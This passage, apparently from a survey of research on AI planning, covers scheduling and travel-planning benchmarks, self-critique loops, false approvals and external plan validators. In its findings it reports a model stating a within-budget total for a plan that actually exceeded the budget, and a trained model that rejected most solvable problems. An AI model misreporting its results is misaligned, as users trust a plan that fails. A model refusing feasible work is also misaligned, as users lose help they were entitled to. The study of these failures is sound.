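The number of constraints doesn't reliably predict how hard a problem is. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, gave 13 models 1,132 scheduling problems in ordinary language and asked for complete schedules without tools. GPT-5.5 did best, producing valid schedules for 55.9% of the problems, but its results varied greatly between problem types.

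In job-shop problems, jobs pass through several machines in a fixed order and each machine can handle only one job at a time, so any conflict is between two steps. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 96% to 100% of these problems, depending on difficulty. In resource-limited projects, several activities can run at once if together they don't exceed a shared supply, such as a crew of workers, so two activities may fit where three don't. Among single-mode projects, where there is only one way to do each activity, GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 57% of the easy ones, 23% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones.

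The job-shop problems had more than twice as many constraints on average, so the type of constraint probably matters more than the number. But the two kinds of problem also differ in other ways, and this comparison can't separate the effects of those differences. These projects have no deadline, so a model could have avoided every resource conflict by scheduling one activity at a time. The models were instructed to produce a short schedule, though, and many of the failures probably came from trying to fit in too much at once.

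How a request is written can also change the result. Sharma and Sharma rewrote 470 of the problems with different names, wording and order but the same constraints, and GPT-5.5's share of valid schedules fell from 84.0% to 61.5%. When only the order of the constraints changed, five of the 13 models, not including GPT-5.5, broke noticeably more or fewer of them. Two travellers with the same requirements could therefore get different plans, one workable and one not, because they listed those requirements differently.

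### Recognising impossible requests

Sometimes no plan can satisfy every constraint, and the right answer is to tell the traveller so. About a quarter of the problems in *BANGLAPLAN* are impossible, often by a small margin. In one, a student has to spend 10 minutes printing an exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then travel 25 minutes to the exam. The earliest she can arrive is 8:35, so she can get in if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30. The request contains all the information a model needs to work this out.

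| Model | Impossible problems recognised | Solvable problems wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without reasoning | 64.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 4.0% |

The second column means little without the third, because a model can recognise many impossible problems just by rejecting many problems. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B recognised nearly two-thirds of the impossible problems, but it also rejected so many solvable ones that only about 35% of its rejections were right. With reasoning, about 94% of its rejections were right.

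GPT-6.1 Sol failed to recognize that one problem was impossible. It produced a plan that exceeded the budget of 61,799 taka by one taka, but gave the total as 60,300. A person would find such a small overrun hard to notice, especially when the stated total is within the budget.

Harder problems reduced the models' ability to build plans more than their ability to recognise impossible problems. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B's share of correct plans fell from 91.6% on easy problems to 59.6% on hard ones, while the share of impossible problems it recognised fell from 96.0% to 90.3%.

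Training can help a model recognise impossible problems, but it can also teach it to reject almost everything. Masud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the correct answers to 834 of their problems. Among the remaining problems, it then recognised 95.2% of the impossible ones but also rejected 89.5% of the solvable ones. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports better results on the narrow task of fitting one network inside another. A small model trained for it reached 99.9% accuracy on a mix of solvable and impossible cases, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.2.

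Older models seldom recognised impossible tasks, with or without tools. In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the four models recognised them in 22 of 240 attempts when planning in advance and 10 of 120 when acting with tools, or about 9% overall. More than half of the 22 successes came from a single task, in which a robot could never pick anything up. The models wrongly rejected a solvable task only once in 1,440 attempts, so they nearly always treated tasks as solvable.

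Among recent models, GPT-5.6 with search tools correctly refused 97% of the impossible trips in TREK, close to GPT-6.1 Sol's 99.6% without tools. These figures don't show whether tools help, because the models and tasks differ. If the request contains all the facts, a model can show by calculation that no plan works, but an agent that has to search must conclude from the results that a flight or hotel doesn't exist. Qi and colleagues could treat a missing flight as proof because their database defines which flights exist. On a real booking site, an empty result may only mean that the agent mistyped the date or that the airline sells its tickets elsewhere.

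## Whether a model can check its own plan

A traveller who doubts an itinerary can ask the assistant to check it. A language model acts as a *critic* when it judges whether a plan is correct. Its most dangerous mistake is to approve a wrong plan (a *false approval*), because the traveller then trusts the plan more than before.

### Writing, judging and revising

In a self-critique loop, the same model writes a plan and judges it. The program running the loop sends the model the problem and the plan and asks for a verdict. If the model approves the plan, the loop returns it. If the model rejects it, the program adds the plan and the criticism to the original request, and the model writes a new draft. After a fixed number of rounds (10 or 15 in the planning studies below), the loop returns the last draft, even if the model rejected it.

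*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. The goal was to have block 3 on block 2, block 2 on block 5, and block 1 on block 4. The first draft of the plan included picking up block 2 while block 3 was on top of it. The critic checked the plan one action at a time and stopped at that move, correctly rejecting it, although it also wrongly reported that block 2 wasn't on the table. The next two drafts contained other impossible moves, and the critic caught both. The fourth draft included a pointless but allowed detour, lifting block 1 off block 4 and putting it straight back, and the critic approved the plan.

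### What an approval is worth

Suppose a critic approves 98% of valid plans and 30% of invalid ones. If 600 out of 1,000 short plans are valid, the critic approves 588 of them and 120 of the 400 invalid ones, so 83% of the plans it approves are valid. If only 100 out of 1,000 long plans are valid, the same critic approves 98 of them and 270 of the 900 invalid ones, so 27% of the plans it approves are valid.

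In general, if a share v of drafts is valid and the critic approves valid drafts with probability t and invalid ones with probability f, an approved plan is valid with probability

vt / (vt + (1 − v)f).

An approval multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by t/f, which is about 3.3 for this critic. This raises the probability that a plan is valid from 50% to about 77%, or from 10% to about 27%. The last column of the table gives the highest false-approval rate at which 95% of approved plans would be valid.

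| Valid drafts | Valid among approved plans, if f is 30% | f needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 7.7% |
| 45% | 73% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 27% | 0.6% |

The middle row shows the Vienna plan with 98% accuracy per claim. Because v falls as plans get longer, a critic must become much stricter about errors to keep its approvals equally reliable.

The critic's error rates can also change with the length of the plan. If it wrongly flags 1% of true claims and rejects any plan with a flagged claim, it approves only 67% of valid plans with 40 claims. But a long invalid plan often contains several errors, and the critic needs to detect only one of them to reject the plan.

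### Redrafting until the critic approves

Asking for new drafts until the critic approves one doesn't remove this limit. Let s = vt + (1 − v)f be the chance that the critic approves a draft. If the drafts are independent, the loop ends with a valid plan on the first draft with probability vt, on the second with probability (1 − s)vt, on the third with probability (1 − s)²vt, and so on. These terms add up to vt/s, the same formula as before.

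Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of getting a valid, approved plan from at most N drafts is (vt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). For the long plans above, this chance is 10% with one draft, 24% with five and 26% with ten. More drafts make approval more likely, but an approved plan is no more likely to be valid.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this limit on 144 writer-critic pairs. The predicted gains tracked the measured ones more closely when the writer had up to ten attempts than when it had three, as the formula implies.

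Redrafting can even make approvals less reliable when some requests are harder than others. Suppose that the critic is the same, but half of all requests yield valid drafts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If each request gets one draft, 77% of approved plans are valid. If the loop continues until every request has an approved plan, only 62% are. Most easy requests pass on the first draft, while hard ones tend to need more drafts, so the critic has more opportunities to approve a faulty one. The loop delivers more valid plans overall, but the share of travellers who receive an approved, faulty plan rises from 15% to 38%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same pattern in programming, where some faulty programs could pass the tests used to check them.

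Revision can beat this limit if criticism improves the next draft, because v then rises from round to round.

### The discouraging results of 2023 and 2024

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 in one attempt, 55 when it critiqued its own plans, and 88 when a validator critiqued them instead.

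The critic approved 92 of the final plans, including 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so the paper gives a false approval rate of 84%. That figure overstates how often the critic approved invalid drafts in general, because it counts only each loop's final plan. When the critic correctly rejected a draft, the loop usually replaced it, so the rejection wasn't counted. The loops averaged 3.48 rounds, or about 348 drafts in all. If nearly all the rejected drafts were invalid, the critic approved only about 13% of invalid drafts.

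*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a similar figure from a separate test of GPT-4 as a critic, which approved 18.6% of invalid Blocksworld plans and 84.5% of valid ones. With 40% of first drafts valid, the formula predicts that 75% of approved plans would be valid, but the share in the 2023 loop was 59%. A mixture of easy and hard problems would make the actual share lower than predicted.

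Stechly and colleagues also ran the loop on other puzzles. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names. The last column shows the results when GPT-4 was given the same request repeatedly, with no feedback, until a perfect checker accepted an answer or it had made 15 attempts.

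| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Perfect checker with feedback | Perfect checker, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four puzzles, in two of them mainly because the critic was too strict. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop discarded good answers and ended on worse ones. Repeating the request with a perfect checker kept most of the benefit, which led Stechly and colleagues to regard the model mainly as a source of ideas. Feedback did help in Blocksworld, where the score rose from 60% when the model was told only that its plan was wrong to 87% when it was told the first error.

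Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about school maths and general knowledge in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4's score on a set of maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of self-correction. Earlier papers had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%, because it could no longer change a right answer into a wrong one.

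### Checking every action against the rules

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results with a more demanding critic prompt. They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. They gave the critic the puzzle's rules in PDDL and told it to find each action's preconditions, check that they hold, and write down the state of the world after the action. They also told it not to skip any steps.

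| Problems | One attempt | Self-critique | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Hard logistics | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

For the 3-to-5-block problems and Mystery Blocksworld, the critic judged each draft five times and the majority verdict counted. Without voting, the score on the 3-to-5-block problems was 85.5%. Models other than Gemini also improved on these problems, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, did not improve on Blocksworld.

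The critic's most common remaining error was approving invalid plans, and it very rarely rejected valid ones. In hard logistics problems, which involve delivering up to eight packages among four cities, writing valid plans was a bigger obstacle than checking them. Even with a perfect checker, the loop solved fewer than four problems in ten because the model seldom produced a valid plan.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critic's prompt, using 1,000 other problems with 3 to 7 blocks. Each row of the table drops one more element than the row above.

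| Critic's prompt | First draft | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-step instructions and worked examples, with five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% |
| No voting | 56.2% | 79.7% |
| No worked examples | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| No rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| No three-step instructions | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| No instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The last prompt still asked the critic to evaluate the plan carefully and to reason before answering, but the gain almost vanished. The loops also became shorter, using about 3,400 model calls for the 1,000 problems, or 1.7 rounds each, compared with about three rounds when the critic had the rules and full instructions. The critic must have approved most drafts on the first check. The drop from 79.5% to 57.5% can't all be due to the missing instruction to verify each action, because the elements were removed one after another and the rules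 and three-step instructions were missing too.

This helps to explain the earlier failures, since a model that has to write out the state after every move is less likely to miss an impossible move. The notation also mattered. With prompts from the earlier studies, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 39.2% to 65.0% on problems in PDDL, but only from 20.3% to 29.7% on problems in ordinary language. Travellers write in ordinary language, so the same critic would probably improve an itinerary less than the PDDL results suggest.

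### Conflicts a critic can see and facts it can't

A critic can check a Blocksworld plan by comparing its moves with the starting position and the rules, all of which are in the prompt. It can check parts of the Vienna plan in the same way. For example, the times of the train from Melk and the opera are both in the text, so the critic can find the clash between them.

If a museum closed permanently last month, nothing in the plan shows it. The critic can only compare the claim with what the model learned in training, which is probably where the claim came from. Careful instructions don't help, because the model can follow each one and still confirm the old opening hours. It can warn the friends that opening hours often change, but it can't tell them whether these have. So even if the critic removed every conflict between items, the Vienna plan would still have the 45% chance of success calculated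 earlier for a 2% error rate per claim.

Recent experiments show a similar divide between problems with explicit conditions and questions of knowledge. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer and then revise, without tools or outside feedback. Some of the tasks were SAT problems, where the model has to label each variable true or false so that a list of logical conditions holds. These problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model, went from 97% to 100% accuracy.

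All five models also improved on expert-level multiple-choice questions, but by less. Gains were largest for DeepSeek V3.1, from 13.5% to 20.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from 16.5% to 23.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest score, gained only about one percentage point, because it corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed another 9.3% from right to wrong. The results of Stav and colleagues suggest that the title of the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues is too sweeping for newer models. Lu and colleagues suggest that models gain less on knowledge questions because confirming a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it.

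### Finding the first error in a long record

An agent's work is harder to check than a finished itinerary, because the record also contains searches, results and abandoned attempts. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built *AgentProcessBench* to measure how well models check such records, using 1,000 examples of agents answering questions, using software tools and serving customers. Human experts labelled all 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. Two experts working separately agreed on 89.1% of the steps, so even a very good critic would not match every label.

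Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode did best of the 20 models. It labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of the records. A record without errors counted as a success if the critic found none. The table gives the model's results for each of the four task sources, with the average length calculated from the paper's statistics.

| Source of tasks | Steps per record | Steps labelled correctly | First error identified |
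|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 3.6 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 6.5 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| BFCL (software tools) | 10.4 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14.2 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

As the records got longer, the critic labelled a larger share of steps correctly but found the first error less often. The decline after the shortest records is slight, and the tasks differ in more than length, so this is modest evidence that length is the cause. Weaker critics' accuracy at finding the first error fell much more on harder tasks. Qwen3-4B identified it in 59.2% of HotpotQA records and 29.2% of GAIA records.

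Checking a plan is difficult partly because one error leads to others. The experts marked every later step that depended on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake. A critic can therefore label most of these steps correctly and still miss the original mistake. In the Shaoxing trip described earlier, it might detect the travellers' arrival at the scenic area after closing time and move the visit to the next day, but leave the invented 06:40 train in the plan.

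Fan and colleagues also found that the critics tended to label steps "correct", especially steps that were actually neutral. On a long record, this produces false approvals, the errors that the formula penalizes most. Stronger models released since then would probably score higher.

### When the writer and the critic share a blind spot

If a model writes a plan that wrongly has a museum opening at nine, it is likely to approve that time when it checks the plan. Its false approval rate is therefore much higher for its own errors than for errors in general, and f in the approval formula must be the rate for its own errors.

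Lu and colleagues tested how well 37 open models check answers on nine kinds of task. Checking helped most when the critic came from a different model family than the writer, and least when a model checked its own answers. The more alike two models' answers were, the more often one approved the other's mistakes. Training models to reason made them better critics of other families but reduced the gain from checking their own answers. One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they write, which leaves less for another pass to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for older families. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and judged single answers, so the size of the benefit may differ for leading models and whole plans.

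A different critic also has to be capable enough to find the errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged solutions to difficult maths problems. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest critic of the three, couldn't identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

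Adding critics helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. In the earlier example, 10% of drafts were valid, and 27% of the plans the critic approved were valid. If a second, equally good critic must also approve each plan and the two critics' mistakes are independent, the valid share of approved plans rises to 54%. If both critics approve exactly the same plans, it stays at 27%.

Real critics fall between these cases. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, each judged by eight language models. On average, a judge approved about half of them. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, at least six of the eight would have approved about 15% of the wrong answers. The actual share was a third. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers approved from 50.7% to 53.4% and did not usefully improve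 the final score. On graduate-level science questions, the same method added 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, so whether extra critics are worth using depends on the task.

A model can still usefully critique its own work if it has something it lacked when writing. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how this can happen. Several drafts may disagree, for example about when the last train leaves Melk, and the critic can use the disagreement to decide where to look. It can concentrate on one claim instead of planning four days of a trip at once, and it can work from a checklist of earlier failures, which may include a requirement that every draft left out. It can also look up the disputed departure in the railway's timetable, which was available to the writer too, though the writer may never have had a reason to open it.

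## Checking plans with lookups, simulators and validators

An external check compares a plan with a source outside the model that wrote it, such as a timetable, map, booking system or fixed set of rules. It can reveal that a museum changed its opening hours last month, which a critic working from memory could not.

### From an itinerary to a list of answers

The checker first has to split the itinerary into claims. "Take the 18:05 back from Melk in time for the opera" contains at least four: a train leaves Melk at 18:05, it runs on Saturdays, it goes to Vienna, and it arrives early enough for the friends to reach their seats. A language model can do this step, but the last claim is easy to miss because the sentence gives no arrival time. Any claim the model misses goes unchecked.

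The next step is to match each claim to a source. Timetables cover the flights and trains, a map service covers the walks, and booking systems cover the hotel room and the opera seats. Opening hours should come from each venue's own page. The checker also has to find the right entry, because a search for a hotel in Naples, Italy, may return one in Naples, Florida.

The checker then compares each claim in the plan with the source. A departure time has to match exactly, a price only has to be no higher than the plan allows, and opening hours have to cover the whole visit. The source may confirm the claim, contradict it or lack the information. For example, a small restaurant may have no page. A careful checker lists claims it could not check separately instead of counting them as confirmed.

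### Simulating the trip in order

Claims that are all true can still conflict, so the checker also has to run through the plan from start to finish. A simulator does this by tracking the time, location and remaining money. The table shows an invented version of the friends' Saturday, which starts at the hotel at 12:30 with €300 left.

| Entry | What it requires | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
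| Tram to the station, 12:35 | At the hotel by 12:35 | 12:55, Vienna station, €295 |
| Train to Melk, 13:10 | At the station by 13:10 | 14:15, Melk, €255 |
| Abbey visit, 14:45 | In Melk, abbey open until the visit ends | 16:15, Melk, €225 |
| Train to Vienna, 18:05 | In Melk by 18:05 | 19:10, Vienna station, €185 |
| Opera, 19:00 | At the opera by 19:00, with €160 for tickets | Fails: it is 19:10 and they are at the station |

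The simulation detects the late train and a missing entry for the friends' trip from the station to the opera.

VAL, a validator from 2004, does the same for plans written in PDDL. It needs the starting situation, the goal and a definition of every action, and it keeps a list of the facts that are true at each point. Before each action, VAL checks that the action's preconditions are in the list. If they are, it deletes the facts that the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true. Suppose a plan has a truck drive from Paris to London and then load a parcel in Paris. The first action replaces "the truck is in Paris" with "the truck is in London", so the second action's precondition is not met, and VAL can report which action failed and why. If every action passes, VAL checks whether the final list includes the goal.

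The first failure is the most informative. Kumar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* that an impossible action leaves the situation after it undefined, so later errors may only be consequences of the first. To check Sunday for more errors, the simulator would need an assumption about Saturday night, such as that the friends skip the opera and go back to the hotel.

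### How much a partial check is worth

Suppose again that each of the Vienna plan's 40 critical claims has a 2% chance of being wrong, and that the checker catches and corrects 95% of the errors in the claims it looks up. The error rate for those claims falls to 0.1%. If the checker can look up 32 of the 40, the plan succeeds with probability 0.999³² × 0.98⁸, or 82%, compared with 45% without any checks. If it can look up all 40, the probability of success is 96%.

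The eight unchecked claims cause most of the remaining failures. They contain an average of 0.16 errors per plan, compared with 0.032 in the 32 checked claims. Even a perfect check of the 32 would raise the success rate only to 85%. A check that caught only 80% of errors but covered all 40 claims would achieve the same rate.

The plan's chance of success also depends on which claims the checker can't look up. In the earlier example with the same average error rate, four risky claims (the opera seats, the last train from Melk and the hours of two restaurants) were each wrong 19.1% of the time and the other 36 only 0.1% of the time. The plan succeeds 95% of the time if the 32 checked claims include the four risky ones, but only 43% of the time if they include none of them, compared with 41% without any checks. The risky claims may also be the hardest to look up, because small restaurants often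 publish no reliable hours and opera seats can sell out within the hour.

These figures apply only if correcting one claim doesn't break another part of the plan. Moving the abbey visit from Saturday to Friday may solve the problem with the opera but cause a conflict with a lunch reservation, so the checker has to simulate the plan again after every change.

### LLM-Modulo

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general design for such checks, called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and outside critics examine it. Hard critics check correctness and are usually programs, such as VAL or a budget calculator. Soft critics judge style or preference and can be language models. If any hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the objections into one message and the model tries again. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the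 model runs out of attempts.

People help define the rules for each kind of task and clarify each request, but they stay out of the loop because reviewing every draft would take too much of their time, and their hints could lead the model to the right answer and make it look more capable than it is. The researchers also preferred critics to a solver that constructs the plan, partly because critics are easier to combine.

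With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of logistics problems. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, because the model rarely produced a valid plan.

The first results on TravelPlanner were low. The best prompting method with GPT-3.5-Turbo had passed 0.7% of requests, and LLM-Modulo raised this about sixfold with a limit of ten rounds. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) reports a pass rate of 2.8% with critics for the commonsense rules only.

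Later that year, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with stronger models, again with up to ten rounds. The prompts contained all the facts needed, so the models didn't have to search. The last three rows come from Natural Plan.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
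|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so the loop could not approve a plan that would later fail the test (the false approval rate f, from the formula in the discussion of self-critique, was zero). The experiment therefore measures how well models repair plans when the criticism is perfect. On TravelPlanner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still ran out of attempts on three-quarters of the requests, though a traveller is much better off with no approved plan than with a faulty one that looks finished.

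Hard requests remained hard even with perfect criticism. GPT-4o went from solving none of the 200 ten-city trips to solving six.

Someone also has to write the critics for each new kind of plan. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write them for these tasks, and after small corrections they worked as well as the benchmarks' own code.

Later systems scored much higher on TravelPlanner, including TriFlow, described earlier, which also used GPT-4o.

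### Flight times in Iti-Validator

Gadbail, Desai and Karlapalem (2025), in *Iti-Validator*, built a checker that looks up real data. It reads a list of cities with arrival and departure times, gets the usual flight time for each leg from a commercial flight database, and applies four rules:

- A traveller can't leave a city before arriving there.
- Each leg must last at least as long as the flight plus four hours for the airports.
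- No leg may last more than twice that minimum.
- Each stay must last at least two days.

The researchers had three models write 100 itineraries for each trip length. The table shows the results for the best of the three, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0, alongside the product rule's predictions based on the error rate per flight.

| Cities | Flights | Flights with a timing error | Itineraries with an error, by the product rule | Itineraries with an error, as measured |
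|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 21.0% | 51% | 48% |
| 5 | 4 | 27.8% | 73% | 68% |
| 6 | 5 | 29.6% | 83% | 76% |

Longer trips failed more often partly because they had more flights and partly because a larger share of the flights were wrong. If the error rate per flight had stayed at 21%, the product rule would predict errors in 69% of six-city trips.

The other two models did much worse. At least 97% of GPT-4o-mini's itineraries were invalid at every length, often because they allowed too little time, such as eight hours for a flight from Tokyo to Dubai that needs about eleven. Every itinerary by Llama 2 7B was invalid, often because it allowed more time than needed, such as five days to get from Paris to Tokyo, which is wasteful but possible.

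All three models are old, and the test was stricter than necessary. The prompt specified allowing the flight time plus one hour, but the checker required the flight time plus four hours. A model that followed the prompt exactly could therefore fail on every flight.

Iti-Validator corrects the errors by delaying the arrival if a leg is too short and the departure if a stay is too short. After these changes, every itinerary passed. The researchers also tried sending a list of the errors back to the model, with up to three attempts on four-city trips. They abandoned this method because the models fixed some errors but left others or added new ones.

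### Precise feedback and bare rejections

A critic can reject a plan without a reason, name one error or list them all. In the clearest comparison, described earlier, Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved far more Blocksworld problems when told the first error than when told only that its plan was wrong. Kumar and Cohen tested which errors are worth pointing out, but they did not test rejections without a reason.

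One method uses a checker only to prepare the prompt. The model tries 60 practice problems, such as finding a way through a maze. A simulator follows each attempt to the first impossible move and works out which moves were possible from that position. This correction goes into the prompt as a short worked example, and the model then tries new problems without a checker.

With corrections in the prompt, 89% of DeepSeek V3's plans for a two-room grid broke no rules, compared with 40% for the same prompt without corrections and 59% for the best alternative method. About 2,000 characters of corrections worked better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems, probably because the model already gets most of the steps in a complete solution right.

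The next table compares ways of choosing the corrections by the share of plans that reached the goal without breaking a rule. The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100 new mazes.

| Corrections in the prompt | With a map of the maze | Without a map |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 57% | 30% |
| All errors | 56% | 28% |
| Last error | 46% | 18% |
| Correct examples from random positions | 51% | 8% |

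Listing every error was no better than giving only the first one. With a map, giving the first error did six points better than giving the random examples, a gap that could be due to chance on 100 mazes. Without a map, the first errors were clearly more useful.

The corrections also have to be right. In a related test on the mazes, the share of plans without an impossible move fell from 57% to 36% when the researchers corrupted half of the corrections. It was 35% when the corrections came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead of the simulator.

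A plan can follow the rules and still miss its goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, an allowed push can trap the box in a corner. Of DeepSeek V3's Sokoban plans, 46% contained only allowed moves, but just 20% also got the box to its target.

These results are compatible with the failure of re-prompting in *Iti-Validator*. Knowing the first error helps a model avoid similar ones, but repairing an itinerary also means adjusting everything that depends on the changed entry. For example, extending a stay in Sydney by a day delays every later flight.

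### When a failed check calls for another search

A plan can also fail because the agent hasn't found a suitable option, and criticizing the plan further doesn't fix that. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system in which one component searches for options and another lists the constraints, including those that appear only in the search results, such as a hotel's minimum stay. A planner writes the itinerary, and a checker gives one of three verdicts: valid, invalid, or impossible with the options found so far. If the verdict is "impossible", another component suggests a new search, for example for hotels in a different city.

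All these components are language models, so the checker can make mistakes that a program would not. The table shows how many of TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests the system passed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Requests passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 37 | 20.6% |
| One check | 53 | 29.4% |
| Three checks | 56 | 31.1% |
| Three checks and up to five new searches | 80 | 44.4% |

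The first check rescued 16 plans, the next two rescued only three more, and the new searches rescued 24.

ATLAS did much better in a test with live web searches, where its pass rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9% after three rounds of feedback. A simpler agent reached 58.9%. But the feedback came from the researchers' own evaluation, which identified every constraint the plan had broken. The 26.1% pass rate is closer to what a traveller would get from a single request, without that help.

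### Checking each condition before going on

Checks can also take place while the agent is still planning. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), the agent first lists conditions that should become true one after another, such as "a hotel within the budget is chosen for all three nights". It acts to make the first one true, and a language model checks whether the result meets the condition. The agent moves on only if it does. Otherwise it tries another action, and after several failures it rewrites the rest of the list.

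On TravelPlanner, this method passed 61.7% of the validation requests with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 65.6% with GPT-4o. Nearly 94% of the plans met all the traveller's hard constraints. For both models, the share of plans that met every commonsense constraint equalled the final pass rate, so every failed plan must have broken at least one commonsense constraint.

The checks explain only part of this result, because a program removed the options that would break the budget or another constraint before the model chose a hotel or a flight. When Jeong and colleagues made the checker approve everything, a separate score for TravelPlanner fell from 96.7 to 75.0. The same change lowered scores far more on tasks without such a filter. On HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by combining facts from several pages, the score fell from 67.2 to 16.2.

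Even when this checker certified that the agent had reached the goal, the final answer was correct only 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue, which has longer chains of facts. In about 76% of the failures on MuSiQue, though, the search didn't find the right page, so the checker kept rejecting unsupported answers until the agent ran out of attempts.

Checking conditions one at a time can also miss conflicts between them, such as when the hotel leaves too little money for the journey home. In the failed TravelPlanner runs, the agent most often got stuck on the hotel or the return transport.

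### Errors that pass every check

A claim can't be more reliable than the source the checker trusts. If the sources are wrong about 1% of the claims and the checker always adopts their version, the Vienna plan succeeds at most 67% of the time, even when the checker looks up all 40 claims. A checker using the old Miyajima leaflet would have confirmed the 17:30 ropeway. A second source helps only if it is independent, and it may have copied the first. Some correct answers also go out of date quickly, so the friends need to check the opera seats when they book, not a week earlier.

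A validator also can't detect violations of rules it wasn't given. Iti-Validator checks that each flight has enough time, but not that an airline flies that route or at that hour. One of the models the researchers tested proposed a direct flight from Surat in India to Doha, which they believe doesn't exist. In their example of a corrected itinerary, the traveller reaches Frankfurt on 10 June instead of 8 June. The new schedule follows all four rules, but a traveller with a ticket for a concert on 9 June would miss it. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their critics to the reviewers of a NASA mission plan, who can at best say they have no objection.

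Unstated needs, which caused most of GPT-5.6's failures in TREK, are a common kind of missing rule. A program can check that a hotel has step-free access only if someone has recorded that the traveller uses a wheelchair.

Finally, a check may fail without anyone noticing. If the flight database doesn't respond after three attempts, Iti-Validator continues with the data it has, so an itinerary could pass with an unchecked flight. Similarly, an agent can write an itinerary even after its search tool breaks. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test with a broken search tool.

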